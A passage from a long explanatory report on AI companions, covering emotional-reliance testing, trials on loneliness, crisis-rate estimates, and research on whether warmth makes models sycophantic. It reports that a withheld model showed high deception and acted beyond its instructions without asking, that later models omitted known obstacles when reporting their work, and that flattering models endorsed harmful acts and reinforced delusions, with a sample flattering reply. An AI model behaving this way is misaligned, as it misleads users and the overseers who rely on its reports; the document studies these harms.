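| Voice for free users, real recordings | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Voice for paid users, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Voice for free users, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The tests differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. On the real recordings, the paid model's failure rate rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI called this a slight regression, noted that it was not statistically significant, and made the model the default voice for paying users.

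As with the A/B test, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no real decline, especially when the test is small. If OpenAI scored each recording as a pass or a fail and compared the two models with a standard significance test, a six-point fall would have been significant with about 270 recordings, so the set was probably smaller than that.

The large gains on the synthetic prompts are somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI cautions that they may not carry over to real use. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and users may keep pushing. The lonely man's conversation at two in the morning would be more like the recordings, on which neither voice model improved. OpenAI had other reasons to launch. Testers had flagged emotional reliance early on, and later rounds of testing found that OpenAI's fixes held up. Separate software can also interrupt a risky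 reply or end the call. The launch may well have been reasonable, but it shows that a lower score on emotional reliance isn't enough by itself to stop a release.

The GPT-Live card does not give a score that would stop a launch. OpenAI has a more formal process for the most serious dangers, called the Preparedness Framework. Under it, the company's Safety Advisory Group checked whether the voice models could reach the "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Emotional reliance is not one of the framework's tracked categories.

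Testing has continued to expand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18, again on deliberately hard cases. OpenAI trained the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. The card uses "blocking" for a different set of tests, the alignment evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI makes it widely available to its own staff. These check whether a model stays within its instructions and is honest about what it has done. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. These should be closer to a real conversation than a fixed set of prompts.

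Each company decides how much these scores count. OpenAI describes its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has withheld a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

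In May 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, but by 2026 poor results had stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise. The decision also had drawbacks for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be making it. OpenAI still had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it had only postponed much of the benefit.

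The faults that stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra were unrelated to emotional effects. Customers also dislike such faults, especially in a model that was supposed to be much better at working without help, so OpenAI could have lost sales and trust by releasing it. By contrast, HH's excessive warmth had brought users back more often.

OpenAI seems to judge a model's results as a whole, even for deception. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released the new models even though it had found that, while they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

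Another version like HH would test the 2025 promise more directly. Users preferred HH and returned to it more often, but OpenAI's own testers found it too eager to please. To keep the promise this time, OpenAI would have to act on its testers' concerns and give up the extra visits.

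## What do users gain, and how many are harmed?

Users liked how it felt to talk to HH, and an A/B test can measure that. How much the launch mattered depends on what such conversations do to people over weeks and months. Several trials have now run long enough to measure those effects, which were mostly small for the average user, some good and some bad. But none of the trials was large enough to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

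### Relief in the moment

The best-supported benefit is short-lived relief from loneliness. In a review that includes his own experiments, De Freitas reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using a task-based assistant. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. Daily sessions still brought relief after a week, but the effect didn't build up from one session to the next.

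The review also covers a six-week trial in which college students given a companion designed for wellbeing felt better, less lonely and more connected to their university than students given nothing. Comparing a product with nothing tends to overstate its benefits, because people often feel better when they get something that is supposed to help. In a trial with a tougher comparison, loneliness fell further among people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day than among people who texted a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. But few people outside a trial have a peer assigned to text them, and the lonely man using ChatGPT at two in the morning probably has nobody else to talk to then.

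The relief may matter enormously to a few people. De Freitas cites a finding that 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what they would have done without it, but if even some of them are right, a company that refused to have such conversations could also lead to deaths.

People can feel close to an AI without being less lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion. Those with closer companionships felt much more cared for and connected than the others, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The researchers suggest that AI meets an immediate need without making up for a wider lack of human contact. However, the survey measured people only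 once, so it can't rule out that the loneliest people formed the closest bonds and became less lonely as a result.

### What a month of daily use does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known long trial, a 28-day study run at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. This trial is also the source of Shi and colleagues' figures on where people seek support. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to receive a personal topic each day, a non-personal one, or a free choice. That made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

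By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause of either change.

Random assignment does allow comparisons between groups. At a given amount of use, people assigned to either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were lonelier but less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics. The coefficient for loneliness was only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

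People talked longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than by text (4.4 minutes), and the researchers adjusted for that difference. The adjustment makes these comparisons less reliable, because someone who types for six minutes a day is keener than the average text user, while six minutes is typical for the engaging voice. It therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

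Dropouts are another weakness. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's fuller report on the project, that 2,539 people were recruited, so 61% didn't finish. If people who were upset by ChatGPT were more likely to leave, the results make its effects look better than they were.

Shi and colleagues found the shift towards confiding in AI both in people told to discuss personal topics and in people who chose their own. Among those who chose, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The group with non-personal topics hardly changed, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the shift.

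People given personal topics moved towards AI but scored lower on emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. These findings are compatible because the dependence questionnaire measures need for the chatbot and distress without it. A woman could feel neither and still start telling ChatGPT about her sister before she tells a friend. For most users, this gradual change in whom they talk to first seems a more realistic concern than anything resembling addiction.

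### Adding a chatbot, and taking one away

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the comparison that the larger trial lacked. They assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. On day 14, the Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support (1.94 against 1.49 on a five-point scale), but the difference had gone by day 21.

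Replika wasn't especially habit-forming for these people. Of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 14 had kept chatting after the trial, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. This suggests that not everyone who opens a companion app gets hooked. But these participants used Replika because a researcher paid them to, and people who download it because they are unhappy may respond differently.

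The trial was also small. With about 77 people in each group, the difference had to be at least 0.45 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The trial would probably have missed an effect half that size, which would still matter to millions of users.

In a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's behaviour invited friendship, through humour, claims of emotion, talk about itself and signs of interest in the user. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that strengthens a particular kind of behaviour when added to a model's internal activity and weakens it when subtracted. They used it to make five versions of the open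 model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that chose the warm version after a short test would overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

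Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They felt better straight after talking, but after a month the warm versions had made no detectable difference to their emotional health or to their loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect on it of a warm version compared with a cold one was probably very small.

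Personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a group who talked to the AI only once, people who discussed politics for a month did better, and people who discussed their feelings did about the same. This comparison is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to the one-session group. But it suggests that confiding in the AI did no direct harm, and that the time could have gone to something more beneficial.

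Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that can signal dependency. Warm versions produced one more case for every 23 people than cold ones, or about 4 in every 100. Warm versions combined with personal topics produced one for every 11. These figures don't establish rates of addiction, because they come from people's ratings of their own feelings, and sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose their daily conversations.

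All of these trials added a few minutes of AI to people's lives. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the effects of ordinary use by having 306 people give up AI for 14 days and 319 give it up for one day. Loneliness fell further in the 14-day group (p = 0.028), and people in that group also reported more social interactions each day. The gap in social interactions grew over the two weeks.

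Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect on loneliness may have little to do with confiding in it. One possible explanation is that, without an assistant, someone who can't get a formula to work has to ask a colleague, and they may end up having lunch together. The participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to see people or expected to feel better. Still, this is the best evidence here that everyday use of a general assistant slightly increases loneliness, and the study should be repeated over a longer period.

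### Why lonely people may simply use chatbots more

The most alarming findings usually come from comparing heavy users with light ones. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much time to spend with it, so heavy use may not have caused these differences.

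Comparing loneliness among heavy and light users can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 out of 100 lonely people use a chatbot heavily, but only 10 out of 100 people who aren't lonely do. Then 50 of the 60 heavy users are lonely (83%), compared with 50 of the 140 light users (36%). Heavy users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has made no one lonely. If heavy use then ended loneliness for ten of them, 40 of the 60 (67%) would still be lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful even though it had helped.

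Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the month. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he will probably become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data will look the same as if the talking had caused the loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano also point out that the associations with heavier use, though statistically significant, were small.

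In OpenAI's data on ordinary use, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional signs they looked for were between 3 and 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations contained more emotional signs. The difference in ordinary use probably arose because people choose voice to talk about their feelings and text for tasks such as editing a document.

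The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shares this problem. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the start tended to be more involved a year later, and those more involved at that point reported slightly lower wellbeing. This indirect link was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. More involved users also spent less time with people in person, which accounted for most of the association.

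The researchers read this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. They may be right, but they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the spring, stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI would give the same answers. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots.

Sixty-three per cent of the original users didn't return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The heaviest chatbot users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as well as they could, but the study still lost a disproportionate number of the people who could have shown most about the effects of a year of heavy use.

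### A small group accounts for most emotional use

Heavy users are still worth studying, whatever the reason for their heavy use. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 from among its heaviest users and 2,333 picked at random. A minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, though the heavy users were slightly more likely to. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so it may have missed those who found the questions uncomfortable.

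They also ran software over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. Among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most showed a given sign rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. For most users these signs stayed level or became rarer over time, but for some they became more common. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

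Intense emotional use isn't necessarily harmful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role play. In 63.2% of the conversations, the user showed at least one sign of relying on the AI too much, such as having trouble disengaging or leaving important judgements to it. But only 9.8% of users' messages contained such a sign, and the researchers saw evidence of harm to the user or their relationships in 12 conversations (10.5%).

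In this sample of donated chats, signs of overreliance were six times as common as visible harm, so a company that treated every such sign as an emergency would mostly interrupt people who had come to no visible harm. We can't turn these figures into a rate for all users, because people chose to donate their chats, and harm that a user never mentioned wouldn't appear in them.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

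OpenAI published its estimate for possible psychosis or mania in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, along with estimates for possible suicidal planning or intent and for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies the same rates to the larger number of weekly users in September 2026, although the rates may have changed since they were published.

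| Signs shown in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added, because one person may appear in all three. The figures are also weekly, so the number of people affected over a year depends on how many recur from week to week. For signs of psychosis or mania, the yearly total must lie between 560,000, if the same people showed them every week, and 29 million, if different people did each week.

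These estimates cover people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic, manic or suicidal in a given week for reasons unrelated to software. Some will mention it to an assistant they use every day, and for some that may be the first step towards getting help. The figure for attachment is a little different, since ChatGPT must play some part in any attachment to it. But a strong attachment may do no damage, and people who have lost someone or live alone may be more likely to form one.

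Even if ChatGPT caused or worsened only a small fraction of these crises, many people would be harmed. For possible psychosis or mania, 1% of cases would be 5,600 people in a single week, and 10% would be 56,000. Both percentages are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real one.

To measure it, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT have such crises, or how the rate changes when OpenAI changes the model. Only OpenAI, or researchers with access to its data, can do the second. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* in October 2025 that the company had published its estimates without any rates for the preceding months. Without those rates, nobody outside the company could judge whether the problem was easing. OpenAI may have had no rates to publish for the time of HH, because it wasn't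 searching conversations for signs of distress then.

The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can alter the results considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those false alarms would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07%. But the software can't count people who hide their distress, or whose delusions sound like an ordinary business plan. OpenAI also chose the definitions and did the counting. Adler's request for regular reports seems reasonable, because a series of figures measured in the same way would be informative even if each one was somewhat off.

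### What collected cases can establish

Journalists have looked for individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

The count of 50 is a minimum, because reporters learn of a case only if someone connects the crisis with the chatbot, has access to the conversations and is willing to talk. Nobody knows how much higher the true number is, so comparing 50 with 800 million does not show that the risk is negligible.

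An individual case can show the order of events, which a survey can't. If a man with no history of mental illness asks a chatbot about mathematics, and over three weeks it repeatedly assures him that he has made a historic discovery, the transcript records what he believed before and after each reply. He might have become delusional anyway, but that explanation becomes harder to believe for every case as similar transcripts accumulate, especially when the chatbot has repeatedly dismissed the user's own doubts. The families now suing chatbot companies rely partly on such records.

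Taken together, the transcripts make it likely that chatbots have seriously harmed some people, though they can't tell us how many.

### How a small average can hide grave harm

In the trials, the average participant was about as well after a month of daily conversations as before. The crisis reports include people who ended up in hospital. These findings can both be true, partly because the trials, like a small A/B test, include too few people to detect rare harm.

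At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, there is about a 50% chance that a group of 981 people would include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. Even if a trial of that size found no cases of some severe harm, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, which is 2.4 million people among 800 million users. This limit comes from a standard rule that when there are no cases among n people, the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n.

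Trials also tend to expose people to less risk than everyday use does. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously for signs of trouble. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night is far outside the range that trial observed. Guingrich and Graziano did compare more and less vulnerable people and found no difference in how much Replika affected their social lives, but only 31 of their Replika users were in the more vulnerable group.

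Even a trial large enough to include the worst cases could miss them by reporting only an average. Imagine an assistant that improves the wellbeing of 999 users in every 1,000 by 0.01 standard deviations, which none of them would notice. It makes the remaining user worse by 2 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from average wellbeing into the bottom 3%. The average effect is:

0.999 × 0.01 − 0.001 × 2 ≈ +0.008

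The average user is therefore very slightly better off, but with 800 million users, 800,000 people are also in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, acknowledges that so few people use ChatGPT in a highly emotional way that effects on them may not show up in platform-wide averages.

A company therefore can't use a good average to dismiss reports of people in crisis, though its critics can't conclude from those reports that ordinary users are being harmed. To find the 800,000, the company would have to count severe cases separately, follow its heaviest users for months, and check whether the number of severe cases changes when it changes the model.

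## Does a warmer assistant have to be less honest?

A company would find it easier to give up flattery if it could keep the warmth that users like. The two are different, since a good friend can comfort someone and still tell her she is wrong, but the April 2025 update of GPT-4o had both. They are hard to separate in a model because models learn from examples and scores in which comfort and agreement often go together. Several common ways of making a model warmer have also made it more agreeable or less accurate.

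### Retraining models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact but write as if to a trusted friend, with reassurance, caring language and acknowledgement of the user's feelings. They then trained four open models and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten replies.

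The researchers compared the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average better reflects the results on plain questions.

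The gap grew when users revealed something about themselves, reaching 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A launch review that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

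Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the new replies. To check for this, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower. Asking a model for warmth in its system prompt, without retraining, also raised errors, but less than retraining for warmth did, and less consistently.

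### How much of the damage comes from warmth?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this experiment should also have included models trained on the original, unaltered replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and made that comparison with three small open models. Training on the unaltered replies lowered performance about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. One model's score on mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on unaltered replies and to 59% after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between rambling chat logs and short test questions.

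This is a good reason not to attribute every extra error to warmth. But it doesn't explain why the cold models in the Oxford experiment kept their accuracy, since they were trained on the same conversations. Perhaps terse replies suit test questions and so hid some of the damage from training.

A second experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence, and it partly contradicts the paper's title. The researchers generated new replies to 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the subject, so that mathematics got direct answers and emotional support got warm ones. Most of the lost accuracy disappeared with either set. However, the models also took a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise gives as true:

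| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone suited to subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Using a warm tone everywhere lowered honesty in all three models, and the varied tone did better each time. The test has only 125 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The varied set also included firm replies to users who were looking for agreement, so tone wasn't the only difference.

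### Whose approval does the model learn from?

A model can also learn to please through a reward signal. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for empathy by having it talk to simulated users and rewarding it according to how they felt afterwards. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the model on Reddit forum posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

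Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left that figure at 34 to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users seeking validation raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model usually couldn't tell which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everybody. Explicitly asking to be told if they were wrong made little difference for posters. The model's rate of clearing those who asked rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who didn't.

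In the earlier reward calculation, a company could reduce flattery by giving users' approval less weight. This experiment suggests that it also matters whose approval the company collects. A woman who wants a frank opinion about her quarrel may get a flattering one because other people gave a thumbs-up to answers that told them they were right.

The experiment shows that training on users' feelings needn't produce flattery if the users aren't asking for it. But it used simulated users and mainly one model. It also doesn't prove that an assistant can become warmer without becoming less honest when nobody wants flattery, because the trained models' scores on a test of emotional intelligence didn't clearly improve.

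### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They endorsed the poster in 51% of 2,000 conflicts where a Reddit forum had blamed the poster, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature.

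The forum's verdict isn't always right. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed such posts to 200 people, choosing cases where the reply they would read also blamed the poster. The participants still sided with the poster 27% of the time, so an ideal assistant would sometimes disagree with Reddit, though hardly in half of all cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that challenged them. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had been challenged. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. The effects were larger when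 participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received challenging advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

These are intentions and messages written for a study, so we can't tell from them how many real quarrels went unresolved. The comparison was also with a model that disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

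Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. One reason is that people enjoy having their view of themselves confirmed. Another is that many didn't recognise the flattery, and called the model "objective" or "fair" when it repeated their side of the story. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had little reason to doubt the verdict.

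One of the experiments varied tone separately from content. Some participants read warm, human-sounding replies and others read neutral ones, and some replies in each style took the user's side. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from taking the user's side, so making a flattering assistant sound more clinical would not solve the problem.

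### Two warm replies to the same message

Suppose the woman whose sister insulted her at dinner writes late that night: "She told the whole table I'm a bad mother. I can't stop crying. I'm going to tell her she'll never see my kids again. I'm right, aren't I?"

A warm and flattering assistant might answer: "I'm so sorry. That was cruel, and you didn't deserve it. You're right to protect your children from someone who treats you like this. Cutting her off takes real strength."

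A warm and honest assistant might answer: "I'm so sorry. Being called a bad mother in front of your family would hurt anyone, and it makes sense that you're still crying. I can't tell you whether cutting her off is right, because I've only heard about one evening. But I wouldn't send that message tonight. It would be hard to take back, and your children would lose their aunt. Did something happen between you before she said it?"

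Both replies begin with the same sympathy. The first then judges the user's sister, whom the assistant knows only from a few lines written in tears, and praises a decision the user hasn't yet carried out. The second acknowledges her hurt without assigning blame. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes the same distinction in its scoring guide for emotional support, where validation applies to a person's feelings and stays neutral on the facts and on who was right.

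In the second reply, the assistant still advises her not to send the message, plainly enough that she can't mistake the reply for approval. A colder assistant could give the same advice in one line, "You don't have enough information to make this decision," but she might close the app and send the message anyway.

Isley and colleagues found that people value this kind of tact. Their participants compared replies that all blamed the person asking, but some had been rewritten to engage more with that person's view. Rewriting blunt Reddit comments this way raised their scores by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Rewriting the models' own replies raised scores by only 0.13, since those replies were already fairly tactful. But the participants were onlookers. If the woman herself is like the people in Cheng and colleagues' study, she may well prefer the first reply to either of the honest ones.

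### Keeping the warmth and removing the agreement

One approach is to settle the verdict before choosing the words. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once in the third person, and compared how much blame the user received. Their score can be written as:

Deference = ½ + (L − H) ÷ 2

Here L is the share of cases in which the model was more lenient when the user told the story, and H is the share in which it was harsher. A score of 0.5 means the model favoured neither version overall. Claude Sonnet 5 began at 0.47. When the researchers told it to be more receptive, its score rose to 0.56, so lenient shifts outnumbered harsh ones by 12 per 100 cases. When they had it answer first and then reword its answer without changing the judgement, its score was 0.48 and its replies still became much more receptive. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same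 pattern.

Training can also teach a model to consider people who aren't in the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had a model list those affected by a conflict, write a range of replies, and judge which ones each person would reject. They then trained the model towards replies that nobody would reject. For the woman's message, that would mean considering her sister and her children. After training, the model cleared 34.1% of the people whom Reddit had blamed, down from 75.0%. The method also led some models to answer as if they were the injured relative, which took another round of training to fix. The figures measure verdicts, so they don't show how warm the replies remained.

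Among the large companies, Anthropic has described its attempt to reduce sycophancy in the most detail. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Anthropic built practice conversations around the ways people push back and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much this training contributed. It also used Claude to grade the responses.

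In some models, warmth and sycophancy overlap internally. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used steering vectors to reduce sycophancy in Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Mathematically separating the vectors for the two traits and adding warmth back raised warmth to 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. Adding warmth alone, however, left sycophancy almost unchanged.

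*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements on current models and scores warmth and honesty separately. A simulated user pressures the assistant over five messages, and another model judges whether the assistant gave in or flattered without grounds, and whether it properly acknowledged what the user had shared. The paper compares three system prompts: an ordinary one, one that puts accuracy first, and one that asks for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

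| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for accuracy alone made all eight models in the study colder. Asking for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models the researchers tried it on, without making any of them colder. The accuracy-only prompt reduced sycophancy further, so some trade-off remains, but it is much smaller than a comparison of the ordinary and accuracy-only prompts would suggest. The researchers wrote the balanced prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, which probably made its results look better. They also chose difficult scenarios, so these figures aren't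 rates for everyday use.

Of the sycophantic failures the judge cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply. The most common failure was giving way to a user who insisted without offering new evidence. If the woman answers the honest reply with "So you're taking her side?", the assistant has to stay kind without changing its advice. A test that stops at the first reply won't show whether it can do that.

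## What happens when a company makes its assistant colder or withdraws it?

An assistant that stays kind without giving way would suit most new users, but some existing users rely on the old one. Suppose the lonely man has talked to the same model almost every night for a year. It flatters him and keeps him up late, but it is also his main source of comfort. Then the company replaces it with a version that gives shorter answers and suggests ringing a friend. The new version may be better for him in the long run, but that night he has lost his way of coping, and he may have no friend to ring. When a company removes a harmful trait, the users it most wants to protect are also likely to suffer most, because they relied on that trait the most.

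### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play worldwide without warning, including for adults who had paid for the feature. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

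The researchers compared 3,072 posts in Replika's Reddit forums from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. These counts don't show how many users became ill, because upset people are more likely to post. When the researchers read 100 posts on themes such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

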